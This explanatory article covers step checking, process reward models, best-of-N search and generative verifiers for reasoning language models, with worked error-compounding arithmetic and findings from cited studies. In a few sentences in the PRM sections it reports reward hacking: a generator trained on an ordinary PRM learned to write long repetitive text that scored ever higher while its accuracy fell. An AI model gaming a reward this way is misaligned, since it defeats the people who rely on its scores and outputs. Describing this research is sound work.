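# Checking reasoning steps and searching over alternatives to make AI reasoning models more reliable

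## What step checking and search are, and why long reasoning needs them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many of these models write out intermediate work, called the *reasoning trace*, before they answer a question, and reasoning models do so at length. Step checking means judging the parts of that trace one at a time to catch a mistake before later work builds on it. Search means trying several lines of reasoning, or several continuations of one line, and choosing among them before answering. Both take extra computation while the user waits, and both need a way to tell sound reasoning from unsound.

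### Sampling a reasoning trace

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the system draws less probable tokens. Because the draws are random, the same model can answer the same question twice with different traces and different results.

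This procedure never removes a token once the system has drawn it, so a wrong sum in the third line stays in the text the model uses to compute the fourth. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that once a solution from the GPT-3 models of the time went wrong, it soon became unrecoverable. The intermediate text still helped. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its score on school mathematics fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

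### What a reasoning model adds

A model cannot delete what it has written, but it can write more text that corrects it, and the training of reasoning models encourages this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version of this training with very little human guidance. The trainers sampled 16 traces for each question, rewarded those that ended in the correct answer in the right format, and adjusted the model to make rewarded traces more probable. They gave no reward for checking or changing course, but during training the traces grew longer and the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began to verify results, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where it reconsiders.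 Reasoning systems have become mainstream since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

This self-revision rarely repaired a mistake in two studies. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and compared each candidate answer in a trace with the next. More than 90% of the passages between answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Checking after the answer led DeepSeek-R1 to correct five failed answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, another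 reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

These counts start at the first candidate answer, so they miss any mistake that a model notices before that. Some models can also locate an error when asked. In an experiment in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), the small model Qwen-3-4B-Instruct read arithmetic chains and worked equations, each with one planted mistake, and had to name the earliest wrong step. It did so correctly in a fair share of cases. The test was easy because the material was short and contained a single error that was known to be there, so the result is weak evidence that a model can find errors in its own long traces.

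### External verification

The *generator* is the model that produces candidate reasoning and answers. A *verifier* judges these candidates, and can be a trained model, a prompted model, a program or a proof checker. Some verifiers give one verdict on a whole solution, while others judge each *step*, a unit of the trace that gets its own verdict. The designer chooses where steps begin and end. Kang and colleagues cut traces at line breaks, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use units of any size whose results the system can check and keep. Smaller steps are easier to judge but require more judgements.

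When an external verifier rejects a step, the system can discard it and have the generator try again from the last accepted point. A model that revises its own reasoning, by contrast, has to correct the mistake while it remains in context. Engineers can also test a verifier before relying on it, using candidates whose correctness they already know.

An external verifier may still depend on the generator. Cobbe and colleagues usually started training their verifier from a copy of the generator, and a verifier built that way may well share some of the generator's blind spots. The most secure verdicts come from comparing an answer with a known one or running code against tests. Known answers are available in training, but seldom when a user asks something new. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that on tasks without such checks,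 the scores of learned judges remain proxies for what people want.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI gave the approach its present form. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps each, and sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from a generator model. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were also labelled correct. They then used these labels to train a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was right. At test time the system sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and submitted the one with the highest verifier score, a procedure now known as best-of-N. Using this procedure, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 and then began to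 fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. By 2023 other researchers had used human labels to train verifiers that judge single steps instead of whole solutions, and had begun to search over trees of partial solutions.

### Producing a correct candidate and recognising it

In best-of-N, the generator has to produce a correct candidate and the verifier has to select it. Either step can fail separately.

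*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right only 5% of the time reaches 92% coverage with 50 attempts. Coverage also depends on how varied the attempts are. Cobbe and colleagues found that longer training kept improving the generator's single best guess but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses. The guesses had become too alike, so they stopped training early.

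Two rates measure how well a verifier recognizes correct candidates. The *true-accept rate* is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Many verifiers output a score, and the designer sets the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong candidates accepted but also causes the verifier to reject more correct ones.

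A gap between coverage and final accuracy indicates where improvement is possible. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) treats a correct answer among repeated attempts as evidence that stronger verification could still raise a model's results. In its account of the GSM8K work, OpenAI expected that recognizing a correct solution would often be easier than generating one, but a verifier can still make too many errors to select answers reliably. Suppose a generator is right 5% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Four of every five answers it accepts will be wrong, and more attempts don't change that proportion, which limits the precision of selection.

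### How small errors compound

The same verifier does far better when it judges single steps, because most steps are correct. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer. The whole trace succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. In general, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t, where p is the accuracy of one step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of success falls to 50% at 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% accurate.

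If the system adds a verifier that catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones, then 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of proposed steps are right and accepted, and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% are wrong and accepted. The error rate among accepted steps is 0.2/94.25, about 0.21%, and 100 accepted steps are all right with a probability of about 81%. The system resamples every rejected step, and since the verifier accepts 94.25% of proposals, the generator writes about 6% more steps than before. If checking a step takes as much compute as writing one, total compute slightly more than doubles.

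The table varies the two rates and keeps the 1% error per step.

| True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Error among accepted steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no verifier | no verifier | 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.53% | 59% | 106 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.21% | 81% | 106 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05% | 95% | 106 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.40% | 67% | 201 |

The last row shows that wrong rejections reduce accuracy as well as adding time, because after each one the system proposes a new step, which may be wrong and still be accepted. The success rate depends on the ratio between how often the verifier accepts right steps and how often it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, success stays at 37%, however many steps it rejects.

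Liu and colleagues prove a general version for systems that allow at most R attempts per step and stop when all of them fail. If the verifier rejects a proposal with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted steps is wrong, a run of N steps succeeds with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N. More retries reduce ρ^R, the risk of running out of attempts at a step, but only a better generator or a better verifier can lower α. Guaranteeing 95% success with this bound requires α below about 0.05% for 100 steps and below about 0.005% for 1,000 steps.

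The alternative is to start again from scratch, which is reasonable for short traces. If each run has a 37% chance of being correct, a system needs fewer than three complete runs on average to get a correct one, provided there is a way to recognise it. At 1,000 steps with the same 1% error rate per step, the average is about 23,000 runs.

### Where the arithmetic stops holding

The 81% figure assumes that each step has the same probability of failing whatever came before it, and that no later step repairs an accepted mistake. It also assumes that a new attempt after a rejection can succeed and is checked anew. Much of the research on checking and search is about what happens when these assumptions do not hold.

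One error often makes later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that assigned numbers to words. On each turn, the models received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even in very large models. Discarding a rejected step therefore has a second benefit, because it keeps the mistake out of the text the generator reads next. The planted errors did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on. However, the history did not include their earlier reasoning, so this result does not show how a mistake affects later steps within one long trace.

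Error rates may also rise with depth. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies tasks where a model must keep track of a changing state, fits a per-step error rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points with every step. If the rate started at 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would be about 0.2%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed constant. The slope is uncertain because the paper fits it to overall accuracy at each depth and doesn't directly measure the error rate on steps where all the earlier steps were correct.

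*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that the risk is concentrated at a few decisive points and that the remaining text becomes more predictable as context builds up. If only 10 of the 100 steps carried the 1% risk, the chance of success without any checking would be about 90%, and a system that could identify those ten steps could save most of its checks for them.

The simple sum is too pessimistic because a reasoning model can notice an accepted mistake, correct it, and still reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues therefore present their formula as a guarantee rather than a forecast. Kang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such corrections are rare once the model has written an answer, but how common they are before then remains an open question.

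How much another attempt helps depends on the task. Liu and colleagues had models attempt arithmetic problems up to 32 times each. On three-digit addition in base 7, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 8% of the time on the first attempt, but after 32 attempts it had answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model never produced a correct answer. Resampling cannot help at a step the model never gets right, and it can do harm. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong proposals and its verdicts are independent, it has an 89% chance of accepting at least one of the first ten wrong proposals it checks. Capping the number of retries limits this risk, but some runs will then end without an answer.

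## Defining an error and training a model to score steps

The arithmetic of compounding errors treated each step as either right or wrong, but someone has to define that difference before a verifier can learn it. A *step verifier* judges each step, and a trained one that outputs scores is a *process reward model* (PRM). Builders train a PRM on reasoning traces with labeled steps. Its scores measure whatever the labels measure, so builders must first choose what a label means.

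### What a step score means

A step is *correct* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps and states nothing false. The *value* of a partial solution is the probability that the generator, continuing from that point, reaches a correct answer. A step makes *progress* if it raises the value. If V(t) is the value after step t, the progress made by that step is V(t) − V(t−1). In reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, this difference is called the advantage.

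The three measures can give conflicting results for the same step. Suppose a generator has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99, a problem it solves 60% of the time, and writes the solution below. The values are illustrative.

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The numbers are 1, 3, 5, ..., 99. | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Add them one by one: 1 + 3 = 4, 4 + 5 = 9, 9 + 7 = 16. | yes | 0.25 | −0.35 |
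| 3. These totals are squares: the first n odd numbers add up to n². | yes | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| 4. There are 49 odd numbers up to 99. | no | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5. Wait, 99 = 2 × 50 − 1, so there are 50. | yes | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| 6. The sum is 50² = 2,500. | yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 1 is correct but makes no progress. Step 2 is also correct, but it starts the generator on a method that needs 46 more additions, and the chance of success drops to 25%. Step 4 is false, but the chance of success after it is still 40% because this generator often corrects the miscount later. A verifier that scores correctness should accept step 2 and reject step 4, while one that scores value should rate the partial solution higher after step 4 than after step 2.

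An auditor checking whether an argument holds needs to judge steps by correctness. Value can be more useful for a search with a limited budget, because continuing from a correct start on a hopeless route wastes computation. Progress separates a step's contribution from the problem's initial difficulty. On an easy problem, a partial solution can keep a high value even after a damaging step. *Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur and colleagues, scores steps by their advantage, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

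Value also depends on the generator. A stronger generator might add fifty numbers correctly, and then step 2 would not lower the value, but step 4 would still be false. Replacing the generator therefore changes what the value-based scores should be, but not which steps are correct.

When a model acts instead of calculating, for example by clicking through web pages, it is often unclear what makes a single action correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that builders of PRMs for such agents have to estimate an action's quality from how the task eventually turns out, which amounts to scoring value.

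### Where a step ends and what follows an error

Most builders use the layout of the text to split a solution into steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained their generator to put each step on its own line. They prompted it with a few examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer and trained it on those for one pass, only to teach the format. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, split solutions at blank lines.

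A solution's layout only roughly shows where its logical steps begin and end. One paragraph may contain three calculations and the next a single remark, and a long step can contain both an error and its correction. The reward-model survey by Liu and colleagues lists scoring every token, merging neighbouring steps, and choosing where to split the text based on a model's confidence as alternatives.

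Steps after an error are harder to label. If the model had gone on from step 4 to compute 49² = 2,401, it would have squared correctly but got the wrong result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind avoided this problem in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* by labelling everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false or if nobody could reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first bad step. The Qwen team dropped all later steps from the training data, reasoning that their validity no longer mattered and could confuse the model.

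These rules suit solutions that never backtrack, but reasoning models often do. In the table, the DeepMind rule marks steps 4, 5 and 6 as incorrect, even though 5 and 6 contain the correction and the right answer. The other two rules discard steps 5 and 6, so a PRM gets no training examples of successful corrections. For long traces, a developer could label each step in light of everything before it and count a retraction as a correct step that cancels the earlier one. Value labels handle retractions without a special rule, because continuations from step 5 succeed again. For traces of this kind, the same survey describes ReasonFlux, a method that combines scores for individual steps with a score for the strategy of the whole trace.

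### Labels from people

*Process supervision* means training a model with feedback on every step, while *outcome supervision* uses feedback on the final result only. Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task, using the school math problems in GSM8K. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged the problem as ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

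In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and a verifier chose among them. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome-supervised verifier and 14.1% with a process-supervised one. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a reasoning mistake with the outcome-supervised verifier and 3.5% with the process-supervised one, compared with 11.4% for majority voting, which submits the most common answer. The first two rates could lie anywhere between about 0.5% and 8%, depending on whether one or both raters had to see a mistake, so the data don't show which kind of verifier is better.

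The outcome-supervised verifier learned to judge steps to some extent, even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right result.

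Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger generator based on GPT-4, harder problems from the MATH competition dataset, and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. Step 1 in the table would be neutral. At first, labellers judged several candidate next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one they had approved. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that led nowhere, which can happen when steps only have to be correct. The team later generated whole solutions in advance and had labellers stop at the first negative step.

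They also chose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, they retrained the PRM on the data so far and sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest, because these contained mistakes the PRM had missed. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, the team estimated that one label on a solution selected this way was as useful for training as about 2.6 labels on random solutions.

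Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat an outcome verifier and majority voting at every number of solutions per problem, and the gap widened as that number grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Treating neutral steps as bad instead of good only lowered the 78.2% to 77.4%, so the distinction between correctness and progress mattered little for selecting finished solutions.

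The outcome verifier in that comparison had trained on different solutions, and on about ten times as many. To remove this confound, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions. At every dataset size, verifiers trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels or on whole-solution labels from the large PRM, which approved a solution only if every step passed. The second comparison is more informative because it removes the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, so the remaining difference is that step labels show where the error is. An outcome-supervised verifier has to infer where a failed solution went wrong, and nearly every solution to a hard problem has an error somewhere. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier DeepMind result fits this pattern, since training on a few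 step labels can work about as well as training on many outcome labels.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and many later datasets use a substitute that needs only problems with known answers. The best-known is Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Zhang and colleagues followed its method for their first PRMs. They cut off a solution after step t, sampled eight completions of it from a model, called *rollouts*, and compared their final answers with the known one.

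Suppose three of the eight rollouts succeed. The *soft label* is the success rate, 3/8 = 0.375. The *hard label* is "good" because the Qwen team's rule requires only one success. The soft label is a direct but noisy estimate of value, with a standard error of about 0.17 for eight rollouts.

Using hard labels means judging a step's correctness by its value, which causes two kinds of error. A correct step on a difficult problem may have a true value of only 0.05. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the method labels the step bad. The method can also label a wrong step good if the model can recover from it. Step 4 in the table is wrong, but its value of 0.40 gives it a 98% chance of at least one successful rollout and so of a good label. The method is more likely to reject step 2, which is correct but has only a 90% chance of a good label because its value is 0.25.

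Additional rollouts make a correct step less likely to be labeled bad, but they also make a wrong step more likely to be labeled good. With 59 rollouts, a step from which the model reaches the right answer one time in twenty gets a bad label less than 5% of the time, whether the step is correct or wrong. A stronger completing model has a similar effect because it reaches the right answer more often from both kinds of step. The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions one countermeasure, a method called Athena that looks for agreement between a weak and a strong completing model.

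Rollouts also take a lot of computation. The Qwen team later built a set of 3 million solutions with eight rollouts per step. If each solution has ten steps, that is 240 million completions. OmegaPRM, the method of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), uses binary search to find the first error with fewer rollouts. It runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution and continues in the later half if any succeed, or in the earlier half if none do. With eight rollouts at each point, a 16-step solution takes 32 completions, compared with 128 for labelling every step. The search relies on rollouts succeeding before the first error and failing after it, so a recoverable mistake can send it into the wrong half.

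### The training loss

To turn a language model into a PRM, Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single number. The system reads this number at the last token of each step, so one pass over a solution scores all its steps. For hard labels they trained with cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [y(t) log r(t) + (1 − y(t)) log(1 − r(t))]

Here y(t) is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, r(t) is the model's score between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the labelled steps. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For soft labels they minimised the squared difference between score and label. Lightman and colleagues instead kept next-token prediction and trained the model to predict a token that stands for the label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng,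 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, which is to train on pairs of steps with a loss that is lower when the model scores the better step higher.

Training with cross-entropy pushes the score towards the share of similar steps that are labelled good. With human labels, this is the probability that a person would accept the step. With hard labels from eight rollouts, it is the coverage of eight attempts from that step, meaning the probability that at least one succeeds. This equals 1 − (1 − V)⁸, where V, the step's value, is the probability that a single completion succeeds. A step with a value of 0.25 has a target score of 0.90, and one with a value of 0.05 has a target of 0.34. A score trained on these rollout labels is not the probability that the step is correct.

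### Which labels teach a model to find errors

A language model can also label the steps when prompted with the problem and the solution and asked for a verdict on each step. Like human labels, these verdicts concern whether each step is correct, but they include the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared model labels with rollouts and human labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each and testing it in two ways. The first test was best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of mathematics and science problems. In the second, the PRM had to identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there was none, and its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

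| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Models trained on human labels located errors most accurately and needed the least data. The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because the judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions. PRM800K's advantage may come partly from its solutions as well as its labels, since Lightman and colleagues had selected mistakes that fool a verifier.

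The results on hard problems fit the bias in the rollout method. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts recognised 91% of correct solutions to school problems but only 41% of those to olympiad problems, where even sound steps often have a low value. The PRM trained on human labels recognised 87% of the correct olympiad solutions. But rollout labels do not always make a PRM too strict. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data recognised 94% of the correct olympiad solutions and located the error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

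The ranking of human labels and Qwen rollouts reversed in best-of-8 selection, though by only one percentage point, and no PRM in the table beat majority voting's 66.2%. Best-of-8 results depend only on final answers, so a PRM that predicts whether the final answer is correct can do well while missing flawed steps. A developer who tuned a PRM using only best-of-N results would have had no reason to prefer the human labels.

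To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this data located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. In a larger run, filtering cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. This is probably because a hard label that the judge has confirmed is close to a label for correctness, whereas a soft label still varies with the difficulty of the problem.

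### Labels from formal tools

For some problems, a program can decide whether a step is valid without sampling or subjective judgment. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) used the compiler for Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, to label steps. It based the labels on the location of the first compilation error and used them to train a verifier.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes FoVer, which uses two formal tools to label reasoning steps. For logic problems it uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 normally checks whole solutions, so FoVer rewrites each step as a separate argument and tests whether its conclusion follows from its premises. For mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translates school-level word problems into statements for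 Isabelle, a proof checker. The resulting labels reflect whether a step is correct, regardless of how well any generator would continue from it. They are available only for problems that someone can express formally, and a mistranslated problem can still yield a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) constructs chains of reasoning whose first error is of a known type at a known position, and uses symbolic verification to confirm it. Rollout methods, by contrast, depend on the errors a generator happens to make. Constructing the errors makes the position of the first one certain, but they may not resemble the errors that generators make.

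FoVer is useful beyond logic and proofs only if a PRM trained on them can also judge ordinary reasoning. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that FoVer's PRMs improved verification on competition mathematics, language inference and general reasoning tasks. It tries to explain this transfer mathematically by bounding the error on new tasks. The bound is the sum of the training error, the error rate of the formal labels, some terms that shrink with more data, and a penalty for the distance between training and test steps. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions of steps to 1 for distributions that share nothing. Logic exercises and exam questions have almost no steps in common, so the distance is close to 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about this transfer, because the error can never exceed 1 anyway.

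The experiments in *VeriBound* do not make up for this. One table reports 78.6% accuracy and an error of 0.082 without explaining how both can be true, and the paper cites the wrong works for several baselines, including PRM800K. It still does not explain why training on formal labels should transfer.

Even a PRM trained on exact labels can make mistakes, because it predicts whether a step is right rather than checking it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that a generator can learn to exploit these mistakes, and that a program that runs the check itself leaves less room for that.

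### Tying step scores to the outcome

Exploitation of this kind is one motive for conditional reward modelling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first fatal error, given that no earlier step was. A fatal error is one after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that a solution of T steps contains none is the product

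S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(T)).

Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give S(3) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. For a solution with the right answer, the training loss is −log S(T), and minimizing it lowers every h(t). For a solution that fails at step z, one loss term raises the probability that the first fatal error is exactly at z, and another, −log(1 − S(T)), moves the score of the whole solution towards zero.

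Much of this is closer to older PRMs than the paper's contrast with "isolated" step scores suggests. Lightman and colleagues also fed all earlier steps to the model, stopped labelling at the first error and multiplied the step scores. The loss for right answers and the term for the position z together equal ordinary cross-entropy on the steps up to the first error. Only the last term is new, and it ties the product directly to the outcome.

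If the final answer is right, training under this definition treats every step as good, so step 4 in the table would count as sound. S(t) is the probability that no fatal error has occurred so far. Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but that likelihood is the value of a partial solution, which is a different quantity. After step 2 in the table, S(t) is 1 and the value is 0.25. The two are equal only at the end of a solution.

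The conditional model's measured gains vary with how it is used. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained all the verifiers they compared on the Math-Shepherd data. When verifiers built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the conditional model reached 56.6%, an ordinary PRM 54.6% and the best alternative 55.8%. With verifiers built on a Llama model, the ordinary PRM was slightly ahead on school problems. The difference was clearest when the scores were the only reward in reinforcement learning. With the ordinary PRM, the generator learned to write long, repetitive text that scored ever higher while its accuracy fell. With the conditional model, accuracy kept improving, and the trained generator solved 43.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, five more problems than the best competing method that didn't use known answers, which solved 26.6%.

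In one experiment in the same paper, Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested how much a verifier gains from training on the position of the error. When they trained it only on whether final answers were right or wrong, accuracy in best-of-N selection fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, the kind of decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw in very large pools. With error positions for a tenth of the data, accuracy at 128 candidates was 47.6%, and with positions for all the data it was 56.6%. Although the positions came from noisy rollouts, training on them let the verifier benefit from larger pools, which had otherwise lowered its accuracy.

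Other researchers try to do without step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that the kind of data and the kind of model are separate choices, so a builder can train a PRM on outcomes alone. ImplicitPRM, described in the reward-model survey by Liu and colleagues, trains a model on final results and scores each step by how much that training changed the probability of the step's text. Zhang, Shan and colleagues reimplemented this method and found that it was worse than an ordinary PRM at guiding a search.

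*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The training rewards only a correct prediction of whether the final answer is right, but the paper reports that the verifier also gets better at judging single steps. Its argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. The solution in the table is a counterexample because it contains a false step but still reaches the correct answer, 2,500. A verifier trained this way would earn its full reward for predicting that the answer is right, even if it didn't notice the miscount.

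## Using a reasoning model to check another model's steps

A trained PRM scores a step without explaining the score. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe two stages, "think" and "judge". The verifier receives the problem and a solution with numbered steps, writes a critique, and then gives a verdict on each step, the whole solution, or both. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three versions: one that only judges whether the final answer is correct, one that gives a verdict on each step without explanation, and one that writes a justification before each verdict.

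*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* contains a short example of such a critique. The problem was to evaluate 0 raised to an enormous positive power. The first step of the solution was that the exponent is a huge positive integer. The second step used the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1 to get an answer of 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model acting as the verifier, accepted the first step and rejected the second, explaining that the rule is correct but doesn't apply because 0 is the base here, not the exponent. It also rejected the last step, which only repeated the wrong answer. A person can check the explanation about the rule in seconds, which would be impossible with a bare score.

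Writing the critique also makes the verdicts more accurate. On the error-location measure used earlier to compare label sources, the same model scored 63.8 when it wrote critiques and 47.5 when it had to output its labels directly.

### A procedure for checking a solution

Asking a model whether a solution is right worked badly with many models of 2024. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) asked several models to judge difficult pairs of right and wrong solutions from their experiments. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions and 69% of the wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a solution was right. The early reasoning model o1-preview accepted all the correct solutions and 31% of the wrong ones.

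For their main experiments they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a much more detailed procedure, spread over several prompts. In paraphrase, the verifier has to:

1. Rewrite the solution as a main claim with supporting lemmas and prove each one in full detail, giving the original the benefit of the doubt.
2. Go through these proofs sentence by sentence and list every suspicious claim as a statement that can be judged on its own.
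3. Ask whether the final answer depends on the claim, and drop the claim if it doesn't.
4. Try to prove the claim, and drop it if the proof succeeds.
5. Try to prove a corrected version, and move on to the next claim if that fails.
6. Insert the correction and work out the answer again. If the answer changes or the argument no longer works, report a fatal error.

Steps 3 to 5 prevent false alarms, but they also let some faults through. A wrong count that the solution later corrects would pass, because the final answer doesn't depend on it. A gap in the argument can also pass if the verifier can neither prove the doubtful claim nor find a correct replacement. Missing these faults is acceptable in a system that only needs the right final answer, but auditing proofs requires a stricter rule that treats any unproved claim as a fault.

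Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,080 solutions to 54 hard competition questions, with 20 checks per solution. The true-accept rate was 86% and the false-accept rate was 17%. Omitting the rewriting in step 1 changed the rates only slightly, to 84% and 18%. Checking each piece of the solution in a separate conversation worsened them to 81% and 23%, so a verifier that judges single steps still needs the rest of the solution as context.

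### Turning verdicts into scores

A verdict of "correct" can't rank two solutions that both pass, so many systems need a numerical score. One way to get one is to use the probabilities the verifier assigns to every possible next token just before it writes its verdict. The probability of "correct" can serve as the step's score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard way to score steps with a generative PRM.

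The probability depends on the critique that comes before it. Once a critique has concluded that a step is fine, "correct" is likely to be close to certain, even if a second critique would have found a mistake. A system can allow for this by sampling K critiques and averaging:

s = (1/K) Σ P("correct" | problem, steps, critique k)

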